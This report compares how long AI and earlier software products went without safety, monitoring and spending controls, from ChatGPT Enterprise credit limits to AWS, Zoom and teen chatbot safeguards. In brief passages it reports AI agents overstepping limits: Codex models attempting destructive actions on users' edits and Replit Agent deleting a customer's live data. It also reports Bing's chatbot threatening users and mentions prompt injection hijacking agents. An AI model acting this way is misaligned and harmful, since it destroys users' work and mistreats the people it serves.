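# Do AI vendors release products before their safety and measurement features, and why?

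## What counts as a safety or measurement feature, and what would show a track record?

Critics often accuse AI vendors of releasing products first and adding monitoring, usage limits and safety controls later. They also accuse vendors of showing buyers impressive demonstrations when buyers need measurements of productivity. ChatGPT Enterprise looks like a typical case. OpenAI launched this version of its chatbot for large organisations in August 2023. It charges many of these customers for advanced features in units called credits. In June 2026, almost 34 months after the launch, it let administrators set a default credit limit for the whole organisation, limits for particular groups and exceptions for individuals.

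The dates alone do not show neglect. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Enterprise* (2023), the product launched with an administrators' console and a dashboard of staff usage, and the company advertised its lack of usage caps. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* show that enterprise customers got shared pools of credits only in June 2025, so before then staff had no pool to use up. The June 2026 limits were also not the first. OpenAI's *New usage analytics and updated spend controls for enterprises* (2026) mentions limits for custom roles from "earlier this year", and an older help page, OpenAI's *Setting usage limits for custom roles in ChatGPT Enterprise*, describes weekly limits that already included a default for everyone. The delay could be described as nearly three years, counting from the product's launch, or as about a year or less, counting from the introduction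 of shared credits.

### The kinds of feature

| Feature | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety control | Prevents or limits harm | A parental control, an approval step, a stop button |
| Monitoring | Shows what a system or its users are doing | A usage dashboard |
| Audit log | Stores a record of who did what in a system, and when | A history of changes to administrators' settings |
| Usage limit | Caps how much a person or organisation can use a product | A number of messages per hour |
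| Spend alert | Gives notice that spending has reached a threshold, while use continues | An email to an administrator |
| Spend cap | Stops further use once spending reaches a limit | A monthly budget |
| Benefit measurement | Estimates what the customer gains from the product | A survey of time saved, a controlled trial |

OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* says that alerts "do not stop usage", though buyers can easily mistake them for caps. Even with a cap, usage can slightly exceed the limit, because requests already running when the credits run out may still finish and leave a small negative balance.

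Monitoring can serve the vendor or the customer. The distinction matters most for AI agents, products that use tools to take actions over several steps with limited human involvement. One example is Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser. The *Operator System Card*, OpenAI's published report on the product's safety tests and known risks, describes monitoring systems that look for threats and prompts that ask the user running the task to approve critical actions before they happen. An employer whose staff used such an agent would learn little about their activity from monitoring that the vendor runs for itself.

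Benefit is harder to measure than use. A dashboard can show that staff sent a million messages without showing that their work got faster or better. In March 2026 OpenAI added surveys to ChatGPT Enterprise on productivity, time saved and quality of work, but the answers are users' own estimates. A randomised controlled trial gives stronger evidence. Researchers randomly assign people or tasks to work with or without a product, then compare the results. A demonstration shows what a product can do on chosen tasks, with no comparison to work done without it. Testimonials are not much better evidence. In the 2023 launch announcement for ChatGPT Enterprise, a manager at the software company Asana said it had cut research time by "an average of an hour per day", with no account of how anyone had measured this.

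### The model and the product around it

A model-level safeguard, such as a trained refusal or a content filter, is built into the AI model or runs on its inputs and outputs. A product-level control is a protection in the product around the model that a user, parent or administrator can see or set. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* makes a similar distinction between safety training and configurable network access.

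OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has both a model-level safeguard and a product-level control against destroying a programmer's work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made in the meantime. As a model-level safeguard, OpenAI trained a new model with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place. Codex also runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that by default confines its edits to the current project. The sandbox is a product-level control because users can approve commands outside it and administrators can manage the configuration.

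The distinction is not always clear. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) groups tools that detect harmful outputs with measures taken at product deployment. These tools are model-level safeguards under the definition above, because they run on the model's outputs.

A vendor can be quick to release safeguards against misuse but slow to release settings that users control, or the reverse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that multiple companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Someone who judged those companies by their settings menus would miss these safeguards, which do nothing for a parent who wants to restrict a child's use of a chatbot.

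### How pricing creates a need for limits

Under seat pricing, the customer pays a fixed fee per user, regardless of use. Under metered pricing, the customer pays for the amount used, which vendors often count in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI began offering Codex-only seats with no fixed fee and no rate limits, billed by token use (OpenAI, *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams*, 2026).

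Asking a model one question costs little, but running an agent can be expensive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Rate Card* for late 2026 lists GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A request with 50,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens therefore costs 15 cents. An agent that made 300 such requests during a long task would cost $45, and an employee might run several agents at once.

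Even under metered pricing, the need for a spend cap depends on the contract. Anthropic sells one Enterprise plan online and another through its sales staff. On the online plan, the whole organisation draws on a single credit balance, and use stops when the balance reaches zero. On the other plan, use adds to the monthly invoice without limit unless the customer sets a ceiling, according to Anthropic's *Usage-based Enterprise plans*. A missing spend cap would therefore be a nuisance on the online plan but a financial risk on the other.

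### Four meanings of "missing"

When critics say that a product lacks a control, they may mean that the control is absent, off by default, available only at extra cost, or undocumented.

When OpenAI introduced its credit pools in June 2025, it told customers in the release notes that there were "no individual rate limits", so a few heavy users could in principle use up the credits their employer had bought for everyone.

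The limit on spending beyond the pool, by contrast, was available in late 2026 but off by default. OpenAI's help page shows the setting as "No limit" until the organisation's owner chooses a figure. Owners could set a limit in a few clicks, but those who never did had no more protection than if the setting did not exist. Leaving a feature off by default can also protect customers when the feature itself is risky. When OpenAI released agents for automating business workflows in April 2026, it left them off for Enterprise customers until an administrator enabled them.

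Some protections come only with a particular plan. When ChatGPT Enterprise launched, it complied with SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect data, but the consumer version did not, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Enterprise, Touting Better Privacy for Business*. A claim that a feature is exclusive to one plan should be checked against the vendor's other plans. For example, OpenAI's *Managing credits and spend controls in ChatGPT Business* describes monthly credit limits for the Business plan, so they are not exclusive to Enterprise.

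Undocumented controls are the hardest to assess because outsiders can't tell them from absent ones. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks online. A blog post from the following week, *ChatGPT Agent*, complained that OpenAI had not said whether it claimed to have the security controls that its safety policy calls "High", and added that such a claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". OpenAI may still have had the controls. Similarly, a low score in a survey of what developers publish, such as the AI Agent Index, shows poor disclosure but doesn't establish whether a control exists.

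A vendor can fairly be accused of shipping a product before its controls only if those controls were missing entirely at launch. A bad default, a high price or a document with little detail may also deserve criticism, but releasing the controls later than the product wouldn't explain any of these problems.

### When is a message cap a safety control?

In 2023, subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a paid consumer plan, could send the model GPT-4 up to 25 messages every three hours, according to gHacks' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Enterprise, hints at ChatGPT Business*. A cap like this might protect the vendor's computing capacity, the customer's budget or the user's wellbeing, and it is a safety control only if it protects wellbeing.

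The Plus cap probably protected capacity. OpenAI lifted it for Enterprise customers, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Team* listed "higher message caps" among the plan's benefits. If the cap had been meant to prevent unhealthy use, OpenAI probably wouldn't have relaxed it for customers who pay more. In February 2025, OpenAI limited each Enterprise user to five queries a month with the model o1 pro mode, citing its "computational intensity".

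A budget cap feels much the same to the user, but the employer sets it and can raise it for someone with a good reason. A wellbeing cap would need a different design from either. A parent's limit on a child's time with a chatbot has to end the session and hold even if the child would pay to continue. ChatGPT's capacity limits often do not end the session. In March 2026, paid users who reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking moved to a smaller model and could keep chatting.

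OpenAI therefore changed usage and spending limits, not safety controls, when it launched ChatGPT Enterprise without caps and when it introduced credit limits in 2026. A capacity limit may help someone who uses a chatbot too much, but the vendor has good reason to lift it once it has more computers.

### Lag, and what a fair test needs

Lag is the time from a product's first public release to the release of a particular control. For ChatGPT Enterprise, the lag was zero for the usage dashboard and almost 34 months for group and individual credit limits. Measured from the release of ChatGPT itself, nine months earlier, the lag for credit limits was about three and a half years. A lag figure therefore means little without the names of the product and the control.

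It also has to come with a check on whether the need existed at launch. For the credit limits, the evidence suggests that the need grew later. Reuters' *OpenAI introduces enhanced usage analytics, AI spending controls for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2026) linked the June 2026 features to the rising costs of heavy users. A co-founder of Zipline, an OpenAI customer, said that Zipline had asked for "granular usage controls" to keep spending predictable. OpenAI chose that quotation for its own announcement, so it is weak evidence alone, but it fits the change in pricing. Vendors have a much weaker case for saying that nobody yet needed controls against harm to users, because a chatbot can harm a child on the day of its release, whatever the pricing.

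Researchers have to choose the list of products before looking at the outcomes, because a list built from known cases of late controls will show that controls come late. The list must also include products that still lack the control. Their final lag is unknown, but leaving them out of the average makes vendors look faster than they are. Discontinued products must stay on the list for the same reason. OpenAI scheduled its Atlas web browser to stop working in August 2026, and any control that Atlas still lacked by then will never get a release date.

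Publicity makes this selection problem worse. The credit limits of June 2026 had their own announcement and a Reuters story, while the administrators' console of August 2023 got a few lines in a launch post about faster access to GPT-4. Few people remember that a feature was there from the start. For example, OpenAI launched the cloud version of Codex with network access switched off, partly to reduce the risk of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or file hijack an agent. It later let users choose which sites the agent could reach, saying users wanted that flexibility. A researcher who searched for new Codex controls would find the list of permitted sites and might record it as a late safety feature, even though it loosened a stricter control that had been there since launch.

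Vendors' launch documents have the opposite bias, since a company describes the protections it has and seldom lists the ones it lacks. These documents are good evidence that a feature existed on a certain date, but much weaker evidence that it worked or of why the company built it. Evidence that a control works should come from tests, preferably run by people with no stake in the result. Motives are even harder to establish, and a vendor's actions, such as which limits it lifts for payment, are often better evidence of them than its stated reasons.

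Release notes alone can give the wrong date for a feature. OpenAI's notes for January to June 2026 have no entry for the introduction of the limits for custom roles. They first mention the limits on 18 June, as "existing weekly limits" that customers could now replace, so anyone relying on them would date the first limits too late. Help pages can fill such gaps, but vendors overwrite them, so an old copy is more useful than the current version. A gap in the documents is not enough to show that a control was absent at launch. Stronger evidence is needed, either a statement from the vendor, as with the credit pools of 2025, or an account from someone who used the product at the time and looked for the control.

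## How long did earlier software products go without monitoring, limits and safety controls?

Long gaps between releasing a product and adding controls predate AI chatbots. Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), opened a limited beta of Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), which rents out virtual servers by the hour, on 24 August 2006. AWS added monitoring almost three years later, separate logins for customers' staff after four years, and email warnings about high bills after nearly six. In September 2026, it introduced a limit that halts a customer's project when spending reaches a chosen amount, at first for only some customers.

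In other well-known delays, the feature already existed but was off by default or cost extra. Microsoft included a firewall in Windows XP but left it off, and later charged extra for detailed records of who had read a customer's email. Zoom had meeting passcodes for years before it made them the default.

### Amazon's cloud, 2006 to 2026

EC2 had metered pricing from the start ("pay only for capacity that you actually use", AWS 2006), so customers had reason to watch their spending. The table gives the lag for each main control in completed months, counted both from the 2006 beta and from 23 October 2008, when EC2 left beta.

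| Feature | Kind | Date | Lag from beta | Lag from full release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudWatch | Monitoring | 18 May 2009 | 2 years 8 months | 6 months |
| Identity and Access Management (preview) | Safety control | 2 September 2010 | 4 years | 1 year 10 months |
| Billing alerts for all customers | Spend alert | 10 May 2012 | 5 years 8 months | 3 years 6 months |
| CloudTrail | Audit log | 13 November 2013 | 7 years 2 months | 5 years |
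| Cost Explorer | Monitoring of spending | 8 April 2014 | 7 years 7 months | 5 years 5 months |
| Budgets | Spend alert | 29 June 2015 | 8 years 10 months | 6 years 8 months |
| Monthly limit for a project | Spend cap | 16 September 2026 | 20 years | 17 years 10 months |

*When Did Every AWS Service Launch?* (Jamieson, 2026), a list by an AWS employee, is the source for the date EC2 left beta. It dates CloudWatch's launch to 17 May 2009, but the table uses the date on Amazon's press release, which is one day later.

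The choice of starting point matters most for monitoring, where counting from the end of the beta instead of its launch cuts the lag from 32 months to six. The later date is defensible because beta customers expect an unfinished product, but AWS dropped the beta label before releasing monitoring. Its announcement, reposted as *Amazon EC2 goes live, past its beta!* (2008), introduced a service level agreement (a commitment on reliability) and listed monitoring among the services AWS still planned to release.

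EC2 had some controls at launch. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Beta*, customers could choose which of their servers were reachable from the internet and which could connect to one another. Each account could run up to 20 servers, or more by special arrangement. At 10 cents an hour each, 20 servers running continuously for 30 days would cost $1,440, so the limit also roughly capped the monthly computing bill. AWS probably meant it to ration capacity during the beta, and the cap was too high to protect a student who expected to spend $10.

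The same launch post suggested that outside developers might build "an advanced monitoring system" for EC2. Customers could also install monitoring software on the servers they rented, but AWS did not provide monitoring of its own. When CloudWatch arrived, the general manager of EC2 said in the press release from Amazon (2009) that monitoring was "among the most requested" features. This case differs from the credit limits in ChatGPT Enterprise, where the need seems to have grown after the launch.

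CloudWatch also cost extra at first. AWS charged 1.5 cents per server per hour, 15% of EC2's original price, and kept the data for only two weeks, according to *Amazon's CloudWatch and other features* (2009), a commentary from that month. AWS later made a basic version free, with readings every five minutes (AWS, *New Features for Amazon CloudWatch*).

The four-year wait for access management looks worse than the wait for monitoring, because it exposed customers to harm. Until AWS previewed the service in September 2010, an account had no separate users. Teams had been sharing credentials, and AWS (2010) said that the new service "eliminates the need to share passwords or access keys". If one developer left, the company had to change the keys for everyone. *Improving Security on EC2 With AWS Identity and Access Management (IAM)* (2010), published within hours of the preview, describes a server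 that needed a key to make regular backups of its own disk. The only kind of key available opened the whole account, so an intruder who broke into that server could take over everything else. With the new service, the owner could issue a key that allowed little more than making backups. Any company with two developers needed this control in 2006. The full release followed in May 2011.

Before the billing alerts of 2012, AWS customers had to look up their costs themselves. AWS's *Monitor Estimated Charges Using Billing Alerts* advised them to log in regularly and check their account activity. BitNami, a company that helped people run applications on Amazon's cloud, warned in *Monitor your estimated AWS charges with Amazon CloudWatch* (2011) that somebody might accidentally leave hundreds of machines running after a test. Software also could not read the billing data directly, so other companies'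 cost-tracking tools had to ask customers for their AWS username and password. This created a security risk, and BitNami chose to show its own users rough estimates instead.

AWS tested the alerts with Premium Support customers in December 2011 and opened them to everyone less than five months later (AWS, 2012). Most customers could use them for free.

CloudTrail, the audit log, records the commands that people and programs give to an AWS account. AWS charged nothing for the log itself, only its standard rates for storage and notifications (AWS, 2013). Customers at first had to turn it on, so those who hadn't would have no such record after a break-in. AWS later turned it on by default for all customers, who could then see the past seven days of activity without any setup.

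The last two features of this period, Cost Explorer and budgets, made spending easier to follow. AWS's *Introducing Cost Explorer* (2014) describes charts of past spending, updated daily. Budgets let a customer set a monthly amount for the whole account or for one part of it, such as a single department's servers, and receive emails when actual or forecast costs crossed a threshold (AWS, 2015). These budgets did not shut down servers, so charges continued to accumulate after an alert.

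### Does a true spend cap exist today?

AWS announced on 16 September 2026 that a project that reaches its monthly spending limit is "paused for that month" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*). In its instructions for the feature, AWS warns that it is releasing the new experience to a limited number of customers. Customers can set limits on up to ten projects. Each limit must be at least $20 or AWS's conservative estimate of the month's likely spending, whichever is greater, so someone with many servers already running must stop some of them before choosing a low limit.

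Ten months earlier, AWS had offered a stricter cap for one specialised service, Amazon Braket, which rents out quantum computers. According to AWS's *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units* (2025), customers can set a spending limit for each device, and Braket rejects any task that would exceed it. Checking a task before it starts is simpler than stopping a website that is already running.

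The newest controls are for AI. On 1 December 2026, AWS announced dollar limits for users and groups on Amazon Bedrock, its service for building with AI models. AWS attributed the change to the rising cost of AI agents (Kelly, 2026, *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*). Administrators can block spending once an account reaches its limit, so the limit may be firm only if they choose to do so.

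Google introduced spend caps at about the same time and for the same reason. In *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, Nambi (2026) announced a preview in July and pointed out that a five-word prompt can set off expensive operations. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) reports that the caps became generally available by November but cover only four services. Google still bills for usage over a cap that occurs before enforcement begins.

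Cloud companies had a reasonable argument for waiting to offer spending limits. *The Sky's the Limit* (2023), an essay on whether AWS should have them, lists as the first drawback that a customer's system goes down when spending reaches the limit, perhaps on the customer's busiest day. Choosing the right limit is also hard. The new AWS feature shows that these are real difficulties. Reaching the limit stops every resource in the project, and if the owner does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the data. A few days before the limit is reached, an optional setting can shut down whatever costs the most. This can delete a custom AI model, which the customer would then have to retrain.

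Willison, a software developer, accepts that businesses dislike outages but expects that most would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. Willison proposes a cap that is on by default, with a clear checkbox to remove it, and has heard from people who avoid AWS for personal projects because they fear a runaway bill. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that individuals and small firms needed a cap long before AI agents existed. For twenty years, AWS's defaults suited large retailers, whose needs differ from those of hobbyists.

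Customers could set up a substitute using Budget Controls for AWS, an open-source tool from AWS that can stop or delete resources when costs pass a threshold. AWS designed it for people new to the cloud, but they have to know it exists and install it, and those most at risk of an accidental bill are the least likely to do so.

Spending caps were technically possible at the time. Google's App Engine, a service for running web applications, began in April 2008 with fixed daily quotas. When Google started charging for extra use in February 2009, it let developers set a maximum daily budget, and an application that used up its budget stopped getting more resources. App Engine was a simpler product than EC2, because Google controlled how the applications ran and could refuse requests without shutting down a customer's server. Google later retired the feature, so the caps of 2026 are partly a return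 to an earlier practice.

Jeff Barr, who wrote the 2006 launch post, recalled in AWS's *Happy 15th Birthday Amazon EC2* that the company's strategy was to release "minimal-yet-useful" services and add features in response to feedback. EC2 also launched without permanent disk storage, so AWS postponed basic features as well as controls. AWS's *Happy 20th Birthday, Amazon EC2* repeats the strategy and says that it still guides the company. Both posts are celebrations written long afterwards, and Barr did not take part in the original decisions about features. But their account fits the record and makes it unlikely that AWS simply forgot the controls. The posts don't explain why billing alerts came after so many other additions, which depends on the economics of early release.

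### Windows XP and the firewall that was off

Microsoft released Windows XP to the public on 25 October 2001. It included the Internet Connection Firewall, which blocked unrequested connections from the internet, but the firewall was off by default and its switch was deep in the network settings. Most home users had no reason to know about it. Microsoft turned the firewall on by default only with Service Pack 2, a free update that it completed on 6 August 2004. The control was therefore available from the start, but ordinary buyers went two years and nine months without its protection.

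A practical reason to leave the firewall off was that it would block some incoming connections people wanted, such as those for file sharing at home or multiplayer games, and each failure would puzzle a customer. When Service Pack 2 turned it on, some programs stopped working properly until users added exceptions.

Between those two dates, Microsoft changed how it developed software. In 2001 the worms Code Red and Nimda, programs that spread between machines without help from users, had infected large numbers of computers running its products. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, then the company's chairman, sent all staff a memo entitled "Trustworthy Computing". He told them to put fixing security problems ahead of adding features when they had to choose between the two. He also asked for products that were secure from the moment the customer opened the box, a standard the firewall in Windows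 XP did not meet.

To act on the memo, Microsoft halted new work on Windows for about two months in early 2002 while some 8,500 staff took security training, looked for ways an attacker might abuse each component, and reviewed old code. In 2004 it made a version of this process, called the Security Development Lifecycle, compulsory for most of its products. Teams had to consider likely attacks at the design stage, run tools that search code for known kinds of mistakes, and pass a final review by security specialists before release.

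Some evidence suggests that this worked. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) compares two generations of Microsoft's server software. Over comparable periods after release, Microsoft issued 24 bulletins about serious flaws in Windows Server 2003, against 62 for Windows 2000. Lipner and Howard were Microsoft security managers assessing their own programme, and the number of bulletins depends partly on how hard outsiders look for flaws. But attackers didn't lose interest in Windows between 2000 and 2003, so a fall of that size is hard to attribute to less scrutiny.

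The Windows firewall was still off by default in August 2003, nineteen months after Gates sent the memo. That month, a worm called Blaster spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had released a fix for only weeks before. An active firewall would have protected most home computers connected directly to the internet, and Microsoft's advice to customers included turning it on. In October 2003, the company announced that its next service pack would turn the firewall on automatically. Another worm, Sasser, spread in the spring of 2004, before the service pack was released.

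The control that would have helped was already on customers' computers, so the need to invent it and the cost of engineering it explain little of the delay. Microsoft had to decide that the control was worth the broken programs and support calls, and it did so after an attack had made the alternative look worse.

### Microsoft's paid audit logs

Two decades later, Microsoft's cloud email service kept basic audit logs for all business customers, but the most detailed records came only with more expensive licences. One of these records showed each time a person or program opened a message. Without it, a customer might see that an account had logged in but not which emails had been read.

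In May 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China began reading the email of American officials. They had obtained a cryptographic key that Microsoft used to sign digital passes to its services, and they used it to forge passes that let them into mailboxes without a password. According to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* by the US Cyber Safety Review Board (2024), a panel of government and private experts, the hackers reached the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

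The State Department, which paid for the detailed logs, discovered the intrusion through a rule its security staff had written to flag unusual access to mailboxes. The rule raised an alarm on 15 June, and the next day the department told Microsoft, which had not noticed the theft. Organisations on cheaper licences did not have these logs. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend government networks, had already been pressing Microsoft to include more logging at no extra charge.

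On 19 July 2023, a week after the intrusion became public, Microsoft agreed to give standard customers detailed records of email access and more than 30 other types of log data. It began doing so that September. It also extended the default retention period for standard logs from 90 days to 180. In February 2024 CISA announced that the expanded logs had reached all federal agencies using Microsoft's audit service, whatever their licence.

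The logs led directly to the discovery of the intrusion, which is good evidence that they were useful but weaker evidence that other organisations would have discovered it sooner if logs had been free. Even with the logs, the State Department took a month to notice the intrusion, and it succeeded because skilled staff had decided what to look for. A small organisation with the same logs but nobody to read them would probably have missed the signs. Logs also could not have prevented the theft of Microsoft's key, which the board blamed on a series of avoidable errors and an inadequate security culture at the company.

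The control existed and worked, and the complaint is that Microsoft charged extra for it. Customers could use it to detect a failure in Microsoft's own security, which makes the charge harder to defend than one for a larger mailbox. AWS, by contrast, charged nothing for CloudTrail in 2013 beyond storage and notifications.

### Zoom and the screen-time tools

The consumer cases involve much longer lags, partly because the way people used the products changed so much after launch.

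| Product | Launch | Control | Date of control | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | January 2013 | Passcodes and waiting rooms on by default for free accounts | 5 April 2020 | About 7 years 3 months |
| Apple iPhone | 29 June 2007 | Screen Time: reports, app limits, scheduled downtime | 17 September 2018 | 11 years 2 months |
| Android phones | 22 October 2008 | Digital Wellbeing: dashboard, app timers (beta) | 6 August 2018 | 9 years 9 months |
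| Facebook | 4 February 2004 | Dashboard of time spent, daily reminder | 1 August 2018 | 14 years 5 months |

Zoom built its video meetings mainly for companies with their own IT departments. Hosts could already require a passcode or hold guests in a virtual waiting room, but many did neither. When the pandemic closed offices and schools, the number of people joining Zoom meetings each day rose, by the company's count, from about 10 million in December 2019 to more than 200 million in March 2020. Strangers began to break into classes and support groups to shout abuse or show pornography, which became known as Zoombombing. On 30 March the FBI's Boston office warned the public about it, citing intrusions at two schools in Massachusetts.

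On 1 April, Zoom stopped work on new features for 90 days to concentrate on safety and privacy. On 5 April, it turned on passcodes and waiting rooms by default for free accounts and some paid ones. This was six days after the FBI's warning and more than seven years after the product's launch. The six-day lag is the better guide to how Zoom behaved under pressure, but the seven-year lag is also relevant because free accounts without an IT department had existed long before the pandemic.

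Passcodes probably stopped strangers who guessed meeting numbers or found old links, but they could do little against the most common kind of attack, in which an insider posts the passcode along with the link. *A First Look at Zoombombing* (Ling, Balcı and colleagues, 2021) examined about 200 posts on Twitter and the message board 4chan that called for attacks on online meetings in the first seven months of 2020. Most appeared to come from insiders, often students who wanted strangers to disrupt their own class. The researchers recommended giving each participant a separate link that works only for them. The study covered calls for attacks, not the attacks themselves, so it doesn't show how many intrusions the new defaults prevented. Waiting rooms are a better defence against insiders if the host can recognise who belongs.

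The screen-time tools of 2018 followed a slower build-up of criticism. On 6 January that year, two large Apple shareholders, the investment firm Jana Partners and the pension fund for California's teachers, published a letter asking the company to do more about the effects of heavy phone use on children. Apple answered, correctly, that it had offered parental controls since 2008, about a year after the iPhone's launch. Those controls let parents block certain apps and content, but parents had no built-in way to limit time. Google announced its tools in May, Apple in June and Facebook in August. The close timing suggests that the three rivals were responding to the same public mood, or to each other.

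The tools differ in how strictly they enforce limits. Facebook's reminder worked like a spend alert. It notified users when they reached their chosen time but let them continue. Adults who set an app limit on an iPhone could dismiss it with a tap. A parent could protect the limit on a child's phone with a passcode, which made it a safety control in the sense used for chatbots.

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) provides the best evidence on whether such limits work. The economists recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and gave a randomly chosen group an app that let them set their own daily limits. Over 12 weeks, this group used the most tempting apps, such as Facebook and Instagram, about 16% less than the others. Setting limits was optional and most people kept using the feature, so evidently many wanted the help. The study shows that time limits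 can change behaviour, but not that the versions from Apple, Google and Facebook did, because the researchers designed theirs to be harder to override and their volunteers had joined a study about phone use.

None of these four products clearly needed its control on the first day. The iPhone had no app store in 2007, and Facebook in February 2004 was a website for Harvard students. The need became obvious at some point in the following decade, but the release dates don't show when. Counting from 2004 exaggerates Facebook's delay, while counting from January 2018 leaves out years in which users and researchers were already complaining.

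### Products that launched with their controls

Examples of software that launched with strong controls are easy to find. Google released its Chrome browser in September 2008 with a sandbox that kept the code on web pages away from the rest of the computer. Barth, Jackson and colleagues (2008), who included members of the Chrome team, tested the design against known flaws in other browsers and estimated in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* that it would have contained about 70% of the most serious ones. People already worried about browser security when Chrome launched, so the sandbox was also a selling point.

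When Microsoft released Windows Server 2003, fifteen months after the Gates memo, most editions did not install the built-in web server by default. Code Red had spread through that component two years earlier, often on machines whose owners did not know they were running it. In the same period, Microsoft left the Windows XP firewall off by default, so how quickly it adopted safer defaults varied by product.

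In both examples the vendor had seen an earlier product get into trouble. Chrome's designers, for instance, could study a decade of attacks on browsers. When EC2 launched in 2006, by contrast, few people had yet received an unexpectedly large cloud bill. If that difference matters, the first product of its kind should have a longer lag between release and controls than its successors, and vendors should have less excuse each time the same need comes up. AI services would then deserve a stricter standard for spending controls than EC2 did, because any cloud company selling AI in 2023 knew that metered bills can get out of control.

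Six or seven cases, most of them famous because something went wrong, cannot test that idea. They do show that long lags occurred well before generative AI, at successful companies with very different products, so the cause need not be peculiar to AI. They also show that a vendor can act within days or weeks when it wants to, as Zoom did with its defaults and Microsoft with its decision on logs. But they don't show how common such lags are, or whether AI vendors are slower or faster than software companies in general.

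A fuller count could start from Jamieson's list of AWS services, which has preview and release dates from 2004 onwards. It lists Amazon Bedrock's preview launch as 13 April 2023. Dollar limits for Bedrock's users and groups came three years and seven months later, on 1 December 2026. EC2 customers had waited five years and eight months for an email alert, which doesn't cap spending.

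## Which safety controls did AI products have at launch, and which came later?

Most well-known AI products launched with some model-level safeguards. Controls for parents and customers often came later, after a lawsuit, a scandal or a loss of data. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT almost two years and ten months after its launch, and five weeks after a couple sued the company over their son's death. But OpenAI's video app, Sora, had parental controls at launch, and AI developers have kept several models from the public for months on safety grounds.

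The table shows how long after launch vendors added each of nine safety controls. As with the earlier software, most of these AI products are well known because something went wrong.

| Product and launch | Safeguards at launch | Control added later | Trigger | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, 16 September 2022 | Self-declared age; content filter by late 2022 | End of open-ended chat for under-18s, 25 November 2025 | Lawsuits from October 2024, questions from regulators | 3 years 2 months |
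| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Trained refusals, content filter | Parental controls, 29 September 2025 | Lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, August 2025 | 2 years 9 months |
| Bing chat, 7 February 2023 | Filters, instructions to the model, waiting list | Limit on the length of chats, 17 February 2023 | Published examples of hostile replies | 10 days |
| Snapchat's My AI, 27 February 2023 | Trained refusals | Switch for parents to turn it off, January 2024 | Journalists' tests, a warning from the UK's data regulator | 10 months |
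| Meta's AI characters, 27 September 2023 | Trained limits on content | Pause in teenagers' access, announced 23 January 2026 | Report on Meta's rules for chats with children, August 2025 | 2 years 3 months |
| Replit Agent, 5 September 2024 | Saved versions that users could restore | Separate test and live databases, July 2025 | Deletion of a customer's live data | 10 months |
| Meta AI app, 29 April 2025 | Trained limits on content | View of teenagers' topics for parents, 5 October 2026 | No single incident | 1 year 5 months |
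| Sora app, 30 September 2025 | Parental controls, watermarks, consent rules for living people's likenesses | Block on videos of Martin Luther King Jr., 16 October 2025 | Complaint from King's estate | 16 days |
| Grok image editing on X, late December 2025 | Some content filters | Block on undressing real people in photos, 14 January 2026 | Mass production of sexualised images | About 3 weeks |

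### Bing's limits on long chats

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a first group of users on 7 February 2023. Within days, people were publishing conversations full of insults and threats from the chatbot. In one, it declared its love for a New York Times columnist and urged him to leave his wife. On 17 February, Microsoft limited chats to five turns a session and 50 a day, a turn being one question and one reply. After five turns, users had to clear the conversation and start a new topic. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions can "confuse the underlying chat model".

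The preview had begun without any such limit, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*, but it had other safeguards. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes filters on prompts and replies, standing instructions that steered the model, and a waiting list. By April 2023, when Microsoft updated that document, it also barred children too young to hold an account without a parent's consent (under 13 in the US).

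Microsoft's cap restrained the model's behaviour, unlike the message cap on ChatGPT Plus. Microsoft soon raised it to six turns, and to 20 by 25 March (Pureinfotech, *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits*, 2023). According to OnMSFT, the limit was 30 by September, and Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, wrote that "nobody hits 30".

### Chatbots and teenagers

Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, opened to the public in September 2022. It asked users for their date of birth, but a child could easily enter a false one, according to the Welsh government's education site Hwb. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intimate conversations with the service's characters. His mother sued in October 2024. The same day, the company announced changes to block sexual conversations with minors, according to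 eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.

In December 2024, days after a second lawsuit, Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* dates the parental controls to that month, but parents did not get them until March 2025. The controls consisted of a weekly email telling parents how long their child had spent on the service and with which characters, and did not let parents block anything.

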